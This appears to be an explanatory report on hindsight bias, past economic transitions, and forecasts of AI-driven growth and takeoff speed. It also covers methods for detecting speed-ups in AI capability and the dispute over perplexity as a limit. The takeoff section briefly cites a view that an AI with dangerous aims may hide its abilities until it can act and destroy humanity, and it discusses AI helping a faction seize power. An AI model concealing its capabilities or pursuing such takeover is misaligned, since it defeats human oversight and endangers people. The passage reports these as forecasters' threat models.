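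In the first experiment, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. One passage described the war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and listed four possible outcomes, a victory for either side or one of two kinds of stalemate. Some students were not told the result. Others read a final sentence that presented one of the four outcomes as the true one, which for most of them was false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

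Students who did not know the result gave a British victory an average chance of 34%, while those who read that Britain had won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the average was 21% among students who did not know the result and 38% among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. The bias thus made each of two opposite outcomes look more predictable to the students who read that it had happened.

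Fischhoff then asked other students to ignore what they had read about the outcome. The table compares the three experiments. A case is one possible outcome reported to one group.

| What students had to estimate | Students | Average rise for the reported outcome (percentage points) | Cases in which it rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely each outcome was | 367 | 10.8 | 24 of 24 |
| What they would have said without knowing the outcome | 80 | 9.2 | 13 of 16 |
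| What other students, who did not know it, had said | 94 | 8.7 | 14 of 16 |

Asking students to ignore the outcome made little difference. A related study found the same problem with people's memories of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of various events on the trips. When they later tried to recall these estimates, they overstated the chances they had given to events they believed had happened.

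It can be reasonable to change one's estimate after learning an outcome. If several similar wars had occurred, another Gurkha victory would be evidence that the Gurkhas were stronger than they seemed. But Fischhoff's second and third experiments show that people do not notice how much they have changed their minds, so they credit their earlier selves, or other people, with knowledge that came later.

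Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues successfully repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people. Seda and colleagues, whose 2025 attempt failed, suggested that the original experiment has low replicability. The size of the effect in the 1975 results is therefore uncertain.

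Hindsight bias may lead people to overestimate how likely the industrial revolution was. In Fischhoff's first experiment, telling people that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds they gave it, on average. If a well-informed person in 1760 should have given lasting growth a 10% chance, doubling the odds would raise this to about 18%. That is a considerable exaggeration, but it would not make the industrial revolution look inevitable.

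Hindsight may have more effect on which evidence seems important. The passage about Nepal mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who had read that Britain won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who had read that the Gurkhas won rated it at 4.1. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor, who wrote that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear." Similarly, we now pick out Britain's coal and cotton mills because we know what followed, and give less thought to Dutch peat and towns.

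Hindsight bias can also affect theories of growth. Back-testing a model without the later figures is a partial safeguard, but whoever chose the formula still knew that growth had sped up. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes the bias as a form of overconfidence, in which people who see few surprises in the past may meet many in the future.

Hindsight can also make past forecasters seem less competent than they were, as Fischhoff warned. It is easy to forget that the classical economists had centuries of failed expansions to learn from and no example of one that had lasted.

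## What do past transitions imply for forecasts of AI-driven growth?

Unlike the classical economists, forecasters today have examples of faster growth that lasted, and some of them think AI could cause another transition. The two great transitions are good evidence that growth can speed up again, but much weaker evidence about when it might, how fast it would become, or how much warning people would get.

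### How AI could restart an old feedback

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) considers whether explosive growth, meaning growth in world output of more than 30% a year, could happen by 2100. At that rate, output doubles about every 2.6 years. Nothing in recent history suggests such an acceleration, since output per head in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years and, if anything, has slowed lately. Over the past 10,000 years, however, world growth has sped up enormously. Davidson offers one explanation for both the long acceleration and the recent steady growth.

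Growth accelerated in the past because more people had more ideas, and better ideas supported more people. This feedback broke down when birth rates fell. Davidson dates the break to about 1880 and thinks that growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating soon afterwards. AI could restore this feedback. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, the economy can use extra output to buy more of them, adding researchers without a rise in birth rates.

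Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give a condition for such a loop to accelerate:

β + r > 1

Here β measures how strongly output responds to the inputs that investment can increase, such as machines and computers, and r measures how strongly technology responds to research. A value of 1 means doubling the input doubles the result, while a value of 0.3 means doubling the input raises the result by only about 23%.

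They take r to be about 0.32, based on data on American productivity. They put β at about 0.3 because investment can currently add machines but not workers, and they attribute 70% of output to workers. If AI could do everything that workers do, β could reach 1.

| | Investment adds only machines | Investment also adds AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.3 | 1 |
| r | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Sum | 0.62 | 1.32 |
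| Output after doubling these inputs | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |

In the first column, doubling the inputs raises output by about half, so the next doubling is harder to achieve. In the second, output grows faster than the inputs, so each doubling makes the next one faster. The sum exceeds 1 when β exceeds 0.68.

This argument depends only partly on history. Davidson's version requires that the old loop caused accelerating growth, which the figures from before 1700 support only weakly. But when Davidson assumes that machines can replace workers, models that economists built to explain the past century's steady growth give a similar result. Erdil and Besiroglu also find the basic argument persuasive even if it turns out to be a poor account of economic history. They give some credence to rival theories in which institutions drive growth, and if one of those is right, adding AI workers might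 raise growth much less.

Explosive growth might not require better technology if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that matching a human brain takes 10^15 calculations a second, which implies a cost of about $15,000 per AI worker at 2023 prices. An economy that invested 20% of its output could then grow by more than 30% a year. If the brain does ten times as many calculations, the same formula requires the economy to invest everything it produces, which is impossible. Computing was halving in price about every 2.5 years, so the tenfold fall needed to offset this would take a little over eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots and assumes that software is as efficient as the brain.

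Davidson also argues, without relying on any of these models, that 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another large rise, since growth has risen greatly before for reasons nobody fully understands. The same uncertainty means that growth could also stagnate. The number of researchers has grown exponentially for 80 years while growth in output per head has stayed constant, so growth could fall if slower population growth leads to fewer new researchers.

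Economists in the survey that Davidson cites expected output per head to grow by about 2.1% a year until 2100, and all of them were at least 90% sure that growth would average less than 5%. They had seen growth figures only for the twentieth century, and nobody asked them about AI.

### What if some work stays human?

The usual objection to forecasts of AI-driven growth is that AI will automate most tasks but not all, and that the remaining tasks, which economists call bottlenecks or weak links, will limit growth. For example, a factory with unlimited designs still has to wait for a safety inspector.

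Erdil and Besiroglu work out how much output could rise if AI did all but a fraction f of tasks at almost no cost. Their result can be written as:

rise in output = (1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, with 0 meaning not at all. Estimates for machines and workers in the United States range from 0.45 to 0.87.

| Share of tasks that stay human | σ = 0 | σ = 0.33 | σ = 0.5 |
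|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times |

Even with σ at 0, automating 90% of tasks raises output tenfold, because everyone who used to do those tasks can move to the remaining 10%. Weak links therefore limit the total gain, but it may still be very large. Whether growth becomes explosive depends on how quickly the gain arrives. A hundredfold rise in output takes growth of about 31% a year if it happens over 17 years, but less than 10% a year over 50 years.

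Several assumptions make the table optimistic. Displaced workers may not be able to do the remaining jobs. Nobody knows what f would be, and estimates of σ for today's machines may not apply to AI. The formula also treats AI's contribution to automated tasks as unlimited, but Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the computers in the world in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American labour force.

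Governments could also create weak links by requiring people to supervise AI in hospitals or courts, or by restricting how companies train it. The industrial revolution offers a precedent. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament eventually lifted the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that regulation may delay AI's effects but is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. The precedent is only partly relevant because England was trying to keep the technology from other countries, not to slow its use at home.

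"Explosive Growth from AI Automation" puts the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and warns against much confidence in that figure. It reports that Davidson tentatively estimated the chance of explosive growth at 30%, conditional on the development of sufficiently advanced AI. Both estimates apply growth models to conditions far outside anything economists have observed.

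### When AI research speeds itself up

Faster growth may begin with a narrower loop, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks when this loop could keep accelerating with a fixed number of computers and human researchers. The answer depends on two kinds of progress:

1. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
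2. Efficiency is how much research a given computer can do on those tasks.

Tadepalli's limit on how much research a given level of AI capability allows has the same form as the weak-link formula, with σ = 0.61. If AI can do half of the research tasks, even unlimited efficiency raises total research only about sixfold. At 90% of tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. Low efficiency also limits the gains. If AI can do every task but the available computers can do only as much work as the existing human researchers, total research only doubles.

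Progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of all the research done so far more than doubles both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli estimates that it brings 3.45 doublings of capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 of efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). In simulations that allow for these uncertainties, progress accelerates in 49% of cases. The outcome depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. Progress accelerates in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves most slowly, and in 85% of the fifth where it improves fastest.

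The 49% is the estimated chance that the loop can sustain itself, and does not cover when this might happen. It could be too high, because the model leaves out the computers needed to train new systems and run experiments, or too low, because companies are in fact buying more computers. It also concerns AI progress, which would have to get past the weak links in the wider economy before world output grew any faster.

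Tadepalli uses nearly the same mathematics as the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who study how weak links limit AI's effect on growth. Other models from 2026 differ in what they treat as scarce. By Tadepalli's account, Cunningham and Shetty compare AI research to picking apples, where AI can reach only a certain height but is cheap enough to pick everything below it. Davidson and colleagues treat AI as one sector in a feedback loop that includes the whole economy.

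### Will output double in four years before it doubles in one?

In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed that AI-driven change would count as gradual if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year doubling begins, and he predicted that it will. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%, compared with the world economy's current rate of about 3%.

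Smoothly accelerating growth passes this test easily. In the growth formula from the first section, each doubling takes 1/2^B as long as the one before, so growth fails the test only if B is above 2. With B at 0.55, Roodman's estimate, the first four-year doubling starts about nine and a half years before the first one-year doubling. With B at 1, it starts six years before.

The test is harder to pass if AI is a new sector growing beside the old economy. A reply to the LessWrong forum post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can replace people perfectly and its output triples every year. World output first doubles in a year when AI output grows from one to three times human output. In the four years before that, AI output grows from almost nothing to match human output, which nearly doubles the total, and any growth in human output completes the doubling. The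 table extends the calculation to other rates of AI growth, with human output held constant.

| Yearly growth of AI output | Rise in world output over the four years before the first one-year doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.9-fold | Pass |
| 3-fold | 2.0-fold | Borderline |
| 4-fold | 1.5-fold | Fail |
| 10-fold | 1.1-fold | Fail |

A sector can grow tenfold every year without any sudden jump in its technology, and its effect on world output will still be almost invisible four years before world output starts to double annually.

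AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checks whether each past doubling of world output came after another that took at most four times as long. It finds two exceptions and a near miss.

| Period | Years to double | Earlier doubling needed within | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–4000 BCE | 6,000 | 24,000 years | No such doubling, though the data are sparse |
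| 4000–3000 BCE | 1,000 | 4,000 years | No such doubling |
| 1300–1600 CE | 300 | 1,200 years | One, in the 1,200 years up to 1200 |

The industrial revolution passes this test. In Roodman's series, too, the average doubling time since 1500 never shortened by as much as threefold from one period to the next. But it shortened almost sixteenfold between the first 5,000 years after 10,000 BCE and the next 5,000.

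Both exceptions belong to the same transition, the spread of farming, so counting them as two exceptions in thousands of years of successes would be misleading. One great transition failed the test and one passed, which is hardly enough to estimate how often transitions fail.

The data are also poor. AI Impacts took them from Wikipedia, which took most of them from De Long. Roodman's figures rely on the same rough population estimates, so the agreement between the two datasets adds little evidence. AI Impacts had to extrapolate the doubling time for the oldest exception. Output rose by $0.6 billion in 15,000 years towards the end of the foraging era. At that pace, the $1.8 billion increase needed for a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. A note from May 2020 still describes the spreadsheet behind the check as "temporarily wrong".

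When figures are centuries or millennia apart, a sudden jump can look gradual, and a change in one estimate can look like a jump. The result for industry is more reliable because the figures are closer together and output grew slowly enough at first to leave several intermediate doublings.

### Would the economy give a warning?

If Christiano is right, people will see AI transforming the economy several years before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he reasons that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is still very useful. He points out that most technologies, including ships and computers, improved this way, and that British output shows no sudden jump at the industrial revolution.

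The British example can also be used against his argument. National output rose smoothly while cotton output grew very quickly, so someone watching only the national total would have missed the growth in cotton, which was the most important change.

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects world output to stay roughly on its present trend until a superintelligent AI suddenly destroys humanity. This is partly because regulators may keep useful AI off the roads and out of hospitals for years, and an AI with dangerous aims may hide its abilities until it can act on them. He also thinks effects can appear suddenly even when the technology improves steadily. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results only in a minor paper, but going from 66 to 200 transforms society.

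Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have had nothing like our effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, so a small change could uncover a large unused ability. But AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so they should find such improvements early. This is a good reason to doubt the comparison with chimpanzees, but it doesn't show that companies will find every important improvement gradually.

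Daniel Kokotajlo's objection to the doubling test applies even if AI improves gradually. His main concern is the point at which people lose most of their ability to prevent a catastrophe, which he thinks may come before growth in output speeds up. For AI to raise world output, it must be cheaper than the people it replaces, and companies must design products, build factories and compete with established firms. Meanwhile, a single system that costs a million dollars a day could help a political faction take power. Power can also change hands quickly, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years.

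Christiano's figures for early British growth persuaded Kokotajlo that the industrial revolution supported this part of his argument less than he had thought. Kokotajlo argues that output and power depend on different abilities and different delays, so one is a poor guide to the timing of the other. He has never claimed that the decisive events must come first.

Robin Hanson compares AI with farming and industry, in which many people improved many technologies over decades or longer. According to Astral Codex Ten, this made him the gradualist in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. But the next of his growth modes would fail Christiano's test if it arrived as a separate sector. A sector that doubled every two weeks would grow from a thousandth of the economy to half of it in about five months.

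Hanson's two methods also give very different growth rates. In a 2001 model of his, which Erdil and Besiroglu describe, growth rises from 4.3% to about 40% a year as machines take over most jobs. Output would then double about every two years, about 50 times more slowly than in the forecast based on past growth modes.

Each pair of these forecasters therefore disagrees about something different.

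| Pair | What they disagree about |
|---|---|
| Christiano and Yudkowsky | Whether a slightly weaker AI would have nearly as large an economic effect |
| Christiano and Kokotajlo | Whether AI will raise output before it gives anyone decisive power |
| Christiano and Hanson | Whether growth follows one accelerating curve or jumps between separate modes |
| Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo | Whether people would lack warning only if AI's abilities jumped suddenly |
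| Yudkowsky and Hanson | Whether one AI project could pull far ahead by improving itself, or progress needs many inventors |
| Kokotajlo and Hanson | Whether power can shift before a new technology has spread through the economy |

Growth data are most relevant to the disagreement between Christiano and Hanson, but the figures before 1700 are too poor to settle it. The other disagreements are mostly about AI, companies and governments, and better data on world output would not resolve them.

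### Where forecasters stood in late 2026

Several prominent forecasts changed sharply in 2026. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, described his own change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Earlier in the year, he had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. By 13 November, he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

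Mathematics was a large part of the reason. AI went from struggling with school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar reward, in 88 hours in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that there was very little sign of AI asking powerful new questions or opening new fields. Patel replied that AI research needs this less than mathematics does, because mathematicians want to understand things, while AI companies mostly want to know which method trains a better system and can find out by trying it. He also cited companies' reports that AI now does a growing share of their research.

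His comparison leaves out that checking a proof takes little computing, while testing a new way to train a large AI system can take a great deal. Tadepalli's model also omits the computing needed for such tests.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel 2026), one commenter who uses AI every day at work reports seeing nothing like what Patel describes. Patel had himself argued for a year and a half that AI's weakness at learning on the job limits its usefulness. Patel's description and the commenter's experience could both be accurate, because AI may speed up research inside a few companies well before it does much for ordinary offices. In that case, output would be a late warning sign.

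Christiano's forecasts have moved further from a gradual transition. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), an interview published on 16 November, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies do not slow down. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as seeing "very little chance" of a transition "that looks smooth".

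So short a forecast would be hard to reconcile with Christiano's doubling test. Suppose that the first one-year doubling of world output begins at the end of 2028. To pass the test, output must already have doubled in the four years since the end of 2024. If it grew by about 3% in each of 2025 and 2026, it would need to grow by about 37% in each of the next two years. The test could still be passed if the economy took several more years to respond to superintelligent AI, but the four-year doubling would then come too late to give warning of the decisive change. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance even when he was its best-known critic.

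Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, by then a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated on 27 November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They disagreed about how likely the narrow loop that Tadepalli models, in which AI improves itself on a fixed stock of computers, is to produce an enormous leap within three years. Erdil put the chance at 10–20% because he found the evidence insufficient. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027. Both thought even a 10–20% chance was high enough to need a serious plan.

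The next table compares the forecasts.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 | Explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain | Growth history and growth models |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023 | About even odds of explosive growth by 2100 | Growth models and the cost of computing |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030 | AI's results in mathematics and AI research |
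| Christiano, November 2026 | One-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, without a slowdown | Automation of AI research |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Over 50% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Automation of AI research |
| Erdil, November 2026 | 10–20% chance of this within three years; median date for full automation 2040 | Doubt that AI can speed up its own progress so much |

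The earlier forecasts are about economic growth and the later ones are mostly about what AI will be able to do, so they are not successive estimates of the same thing. An AI could outperform every expert in 2029 without world output growing by 30% that year. Predicting growth from AI's abilities also depends on the arguments about weak links, regulation and delay, which have advanced much less than AI has.

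The later forecasts also rely very little on growth data. Patel's forecast for superintelligence moved from most of a decade away to 2030 or sooner in about three months, during which no important new evidence emerged about growth before 1700. Erdil relies more on history. *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an earlier interview with Erdil and Besiroglu, describes the industrial revolution as a set of complementary changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities, with more horsepower being only one part. By the same reasoning, very clever AI would be only one of many things needed to transform the economy. Yet Erdil's median for full automation is now only 14 years away, so he too has probably given more weight to recent AI than to the slow pace of earlier transitions.

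The new forecasts are also not independent of one another. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) says he shortened his forecast after recent events, and that Christiano's interview then pushed him further in the same direction. Patel had been debating the question with other forecasters for months before he changed his mind. When several people revise their forecasts in the same few weeks, they may be reacting to the same few reports from AI companies and to each other.

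Erdil also made predictions that anyone can check within a year. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

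## Can a speed-up in AI progress be recognised as it begins?

Kokotajlo and Erdil can compare their forecasts with events at the end of 2027, but if Kokotajlo is right, that would be late to recognise a speed-up. Observers of AI have much better data than observers of past transitions had. Companies release dozens of AI models a year and outsiders test most of them, so a change of pace might show within months. Economists, who had one growth figure a year, took about five years to notice changes in American productivity. But in 2026, different measures of AI conflicted on whether progress had sped up, and the companies also gave conflicting answers.

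### Putting many tests on one scale

Researchers mostly track AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks scored out of 100%. Each benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty. Two weak models may both score zero on a hard one even if one is much better, and the best models often get nearly everything right within a year or two of the benchmark's release. After that, it can't measure further progress.

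Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join many benchmarks into one long scale. Most of them work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They give each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point as capability increases. On a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, GPT-4, from March 2023, would score 23% with its estimated capability of 1.60, and GPT-5, from 2025, would score 88% with its estimated capability of 2.65.

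Only the scores are known, so a computer searches for the model capabilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. Scores from models tested on both an old and a new benchmark show how the two benchmarks compare in difficulty. If several models score 95% on the old one and 50% on the new one, the new one must be harder, and the formula gives the difference in difficulty. Ho and colleagues estimated 253 numbers from 1,324 scores, which covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They fixed the scale's zero and unit by setting one old benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

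The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.67. The formula contains no dates, so it does not force this trend to be a straight line. The result also depends little on any particular benchmark. When Ho and colleagues repeated the estimate 100 times, dropping benchmarks at random, the median gain was 0.54 units a year.

A single number can't describe everything a model does. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The method also probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any model does well on them. The scale is therefore least reliable at the top, where a speed-up would first appear.

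### A speed-up inserted into invented data

To find out how soon this scale would reveal a faster pace, Ho and colleagues invented data in which they knew the answer:

1. They gave imaginary models a capability that rose steadily, with small random errors, and doubled the pace from the start of 2027.
2. They gave 30 imaginary benchmarks difficulties that kept rising at the original pace.
3. They had each model take a random quarter of the benchmarks, calculated its scores and discarded any that were very high or very low.
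4. They then set aside the true capabilities and estimated them from the scores alone.
5. They fitted two joined straight lines to the best models, letting the computer choose where the lines met. If the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set ratio, they counted a speed-up.

In the main example, this method detected the doubling about three months after it began. In other runs with moderate errors, detection took two to three months when all the models sped up.

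So little time was enough because a doubling of the pace is large compared with the random errors, and new data arrive every week or so. One set of example settings has 600 models in ten years, or 15 in three months, with a typical random error of 0.05 units. If the pace doubles from 0.55 units a year, a model released three months later is about 0.14 units above the old trend, nearly three times the typical error. The 15 models average about 0.07 units above it, more than five times the standard error of their average. This rough calculation makes detection look somewhat too easy, because it uses all the models instead of only the best ones and treats the old trend as known.

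The size of the errors affected detection time most. Raising them from half to four times the moderate level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all the models sped up than when only a quarter did. Whether the pace doubled or rose eightfold made surprisingly little difference.

The method also raised many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues generated data with no speed-up, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the errors and the length of the record. If one in ten of the periods examined contained a real speed-up and the method caught every one, 100 periods would produce 10 correct alarms and 34 false ones, so fewer than a quarter would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible speed-ups for further investigation.

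The simulation assumes that the pace changes abruptly and stays changed, that one number describes a model, that random errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and that there is a steady supply of new models and suitable benchmarks. Real models often share a common base, so 15 of them may provide much less evidence than 15 independent cases. Companies also release models at an uneven rate. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 in about five weeks in the autumn of 2026, as Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its top models that September, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A burst of releases or a pause could look like a change in the pace of research.

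When Ho and colleagues applied the method to real scores, it found that the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024, a 1.95-fold increase that fell just short of their twofold threshold. The usual explanation for faster progress is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but these came several months later. Ho and colleagues found the break using data that ran well into 2025, so an observer in the summer of 2024 might not have noticed it. When they extended the trend from September 2024, it slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

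### How one test can turn steady progress into a jump

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar, game-like environments. People could solve all the environments, while leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup. That month, Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

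The benchmark formula can produce this apparent dramatic speed-up even from steady progress. The next table uses two invented tests of equal difficulty and assumes that capability rises by exactly 0.55 units a year. The gentle test has a slope of 2 and the steep one a slope of 15.

| Years from start | Score on the gentle test | Score on the steep test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.03% |
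| 1 | 37% | 1.6% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 63% | 98% |
| 2.5 | 75% | 100% |

Someone watching only the steep test would see no progress for a year, then a sudden leap, then no progress again. A steep slope is likely when a test's tasks are about equally hard, because a model that can do one can soon do most of them.

For ARC-AGI-3, a rise from 1% to 70.3% requires the slope times the gain in capability to be about 5.5. At 0.55 units a year, capability grows by 0.37 units in eight months, so a slope of 15 would explain the rise without any speed-up. If the pace had doubled, a slope of 7.4 would be enough. We can't tell from the scores on this one test which explanation is right, because nobody knows the test's slope in advance. Models may also have improved more at this kind of puzzle than at other things.

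Test scores also depend on how the test is run. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, nearly 30 points more than with the standard setup. A perfect score also means the test can't measure further improvement in that model's successors.

### Task length and combined scores

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a success rate of about 50%. Length here means the time the task takes a skilled person, and most of the tasks are in software. *AI R&D Automation* lists this length for one leading model from each year: 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024 and about 6 hours in 2025.

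Listing the models by year hides a substantial speed-up. Growth by factors of 8, 10 and 9 looks very fast but steady, because the list ignores the uneven gaps between releases. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the full version of o1 in December 2024, and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Task length therefore doubled about every 6.3 months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every 3.8 months between o1 and GPT-5.2. METR's own researchers had found signs of a similar change beginning in 2024, with the doubling time falling from seven months to four.

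Ho and colleagues found that their capability scale predicts METR's task lengths fairly well:

task length in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

The formula gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 46 minutes for o1, close to METR's figures. Some agreement was inevitable because Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to METR's data, though they kept back about 40% of the models to check it.

By this formula, a gain of 0.55 units a year makes task length grow 7.6-fold a year. A straight line on the combined scale therefore means exponential growth in task length, and a company that reports steady gains on the index may still be reporting extremely rapid change. Whether progress has sped up depends partly on which trend counts as normal, just as a productivity slowdown looks different depending on whether one expects growth by a constant amount or a constant percentage each year.

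A model can also do well on one combined index and less well on another. Google DeepMind found that its Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026, scored above the trend on the company's internal index. The forecasting firm FutureSearch noted that Argon came ninth on a public index from the company Artificial Analysis. Both results could be correct, because a model can be better than its maker's past progress would suggest and still be behind its competitors. The two indices may also give different weights to the same abilities.

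### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use a measure based on perplexity rather than benchmarks. Large language models first learn to predict the next fragment of a text, a stage called pretraining, and perplexity measures how uncertain their predictions are. A perplexity of 2 means that a model is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss, and a lower loss is better.

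The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of 2.7) to about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1), the level at which its models began to solve open mathematical problems. OpenAI measures this loss on private code that it keeps out of training, so a model can't have memorised the answers. Publishing the figures shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but Pachocki thought the need for shared safety standards outweighed this (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

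Pachocki wanted companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has serious drawbacks as a limit. The biggest is that loss does not reflect any of the gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards models for good results and has produced much of the recent progress in AI.

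The table shows this for four OpenAI models. The losses and the scores on Anthropic's capability index are Kaplan's figures, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news article. The capabilities are Ho and colleagues' estimates, and the task lengths are calculated from their formula. For o1 and o3, the estimates are for the high-effort versions.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Capability (Ho and colleagues) | Implied task length |
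|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 | 7 minutes |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 | 46 minutes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 2.51 | 108 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 | 23 minutes |

An observer who looked only at loss would have seen almost no difference between GPT-4o and o3, although the implied task length rose 15-fold. The same observer would have rated GPT-4.5 above GPT-4o, o1 and o3, although both combined scales put it behind o1 and o3. The two scales agree closely, probably because they draw on similar test scores, so they hardly count as separate evidence.

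Kaplan also objects that if loss became a limit, a company could change its training methods or the format of the evaluation so that its loss looked worse while its model remained just as capable. It might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to recent incidents. Companies also measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the loss curves but not their levels.

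In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that perplexity misses about half of the progress in reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's capability index rose 52% as fast as for the best downloadable models overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. He isn't sure that this applies to the leading companies' private models. If it does, doubling the pace of progress outside pretraining would make the index rise about one and a half times as fast without changing the trend in perplexity.

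Perplexity could still help explain a speed-up. If the index rises faster while loss keeps falling at its old rate, the cause is probably in the later stages of training. If loss also falls faster, pretraining is probably part of the cause, but the improvement could come from better methods or just bigger computers.

### Finding the cause of a speed-up

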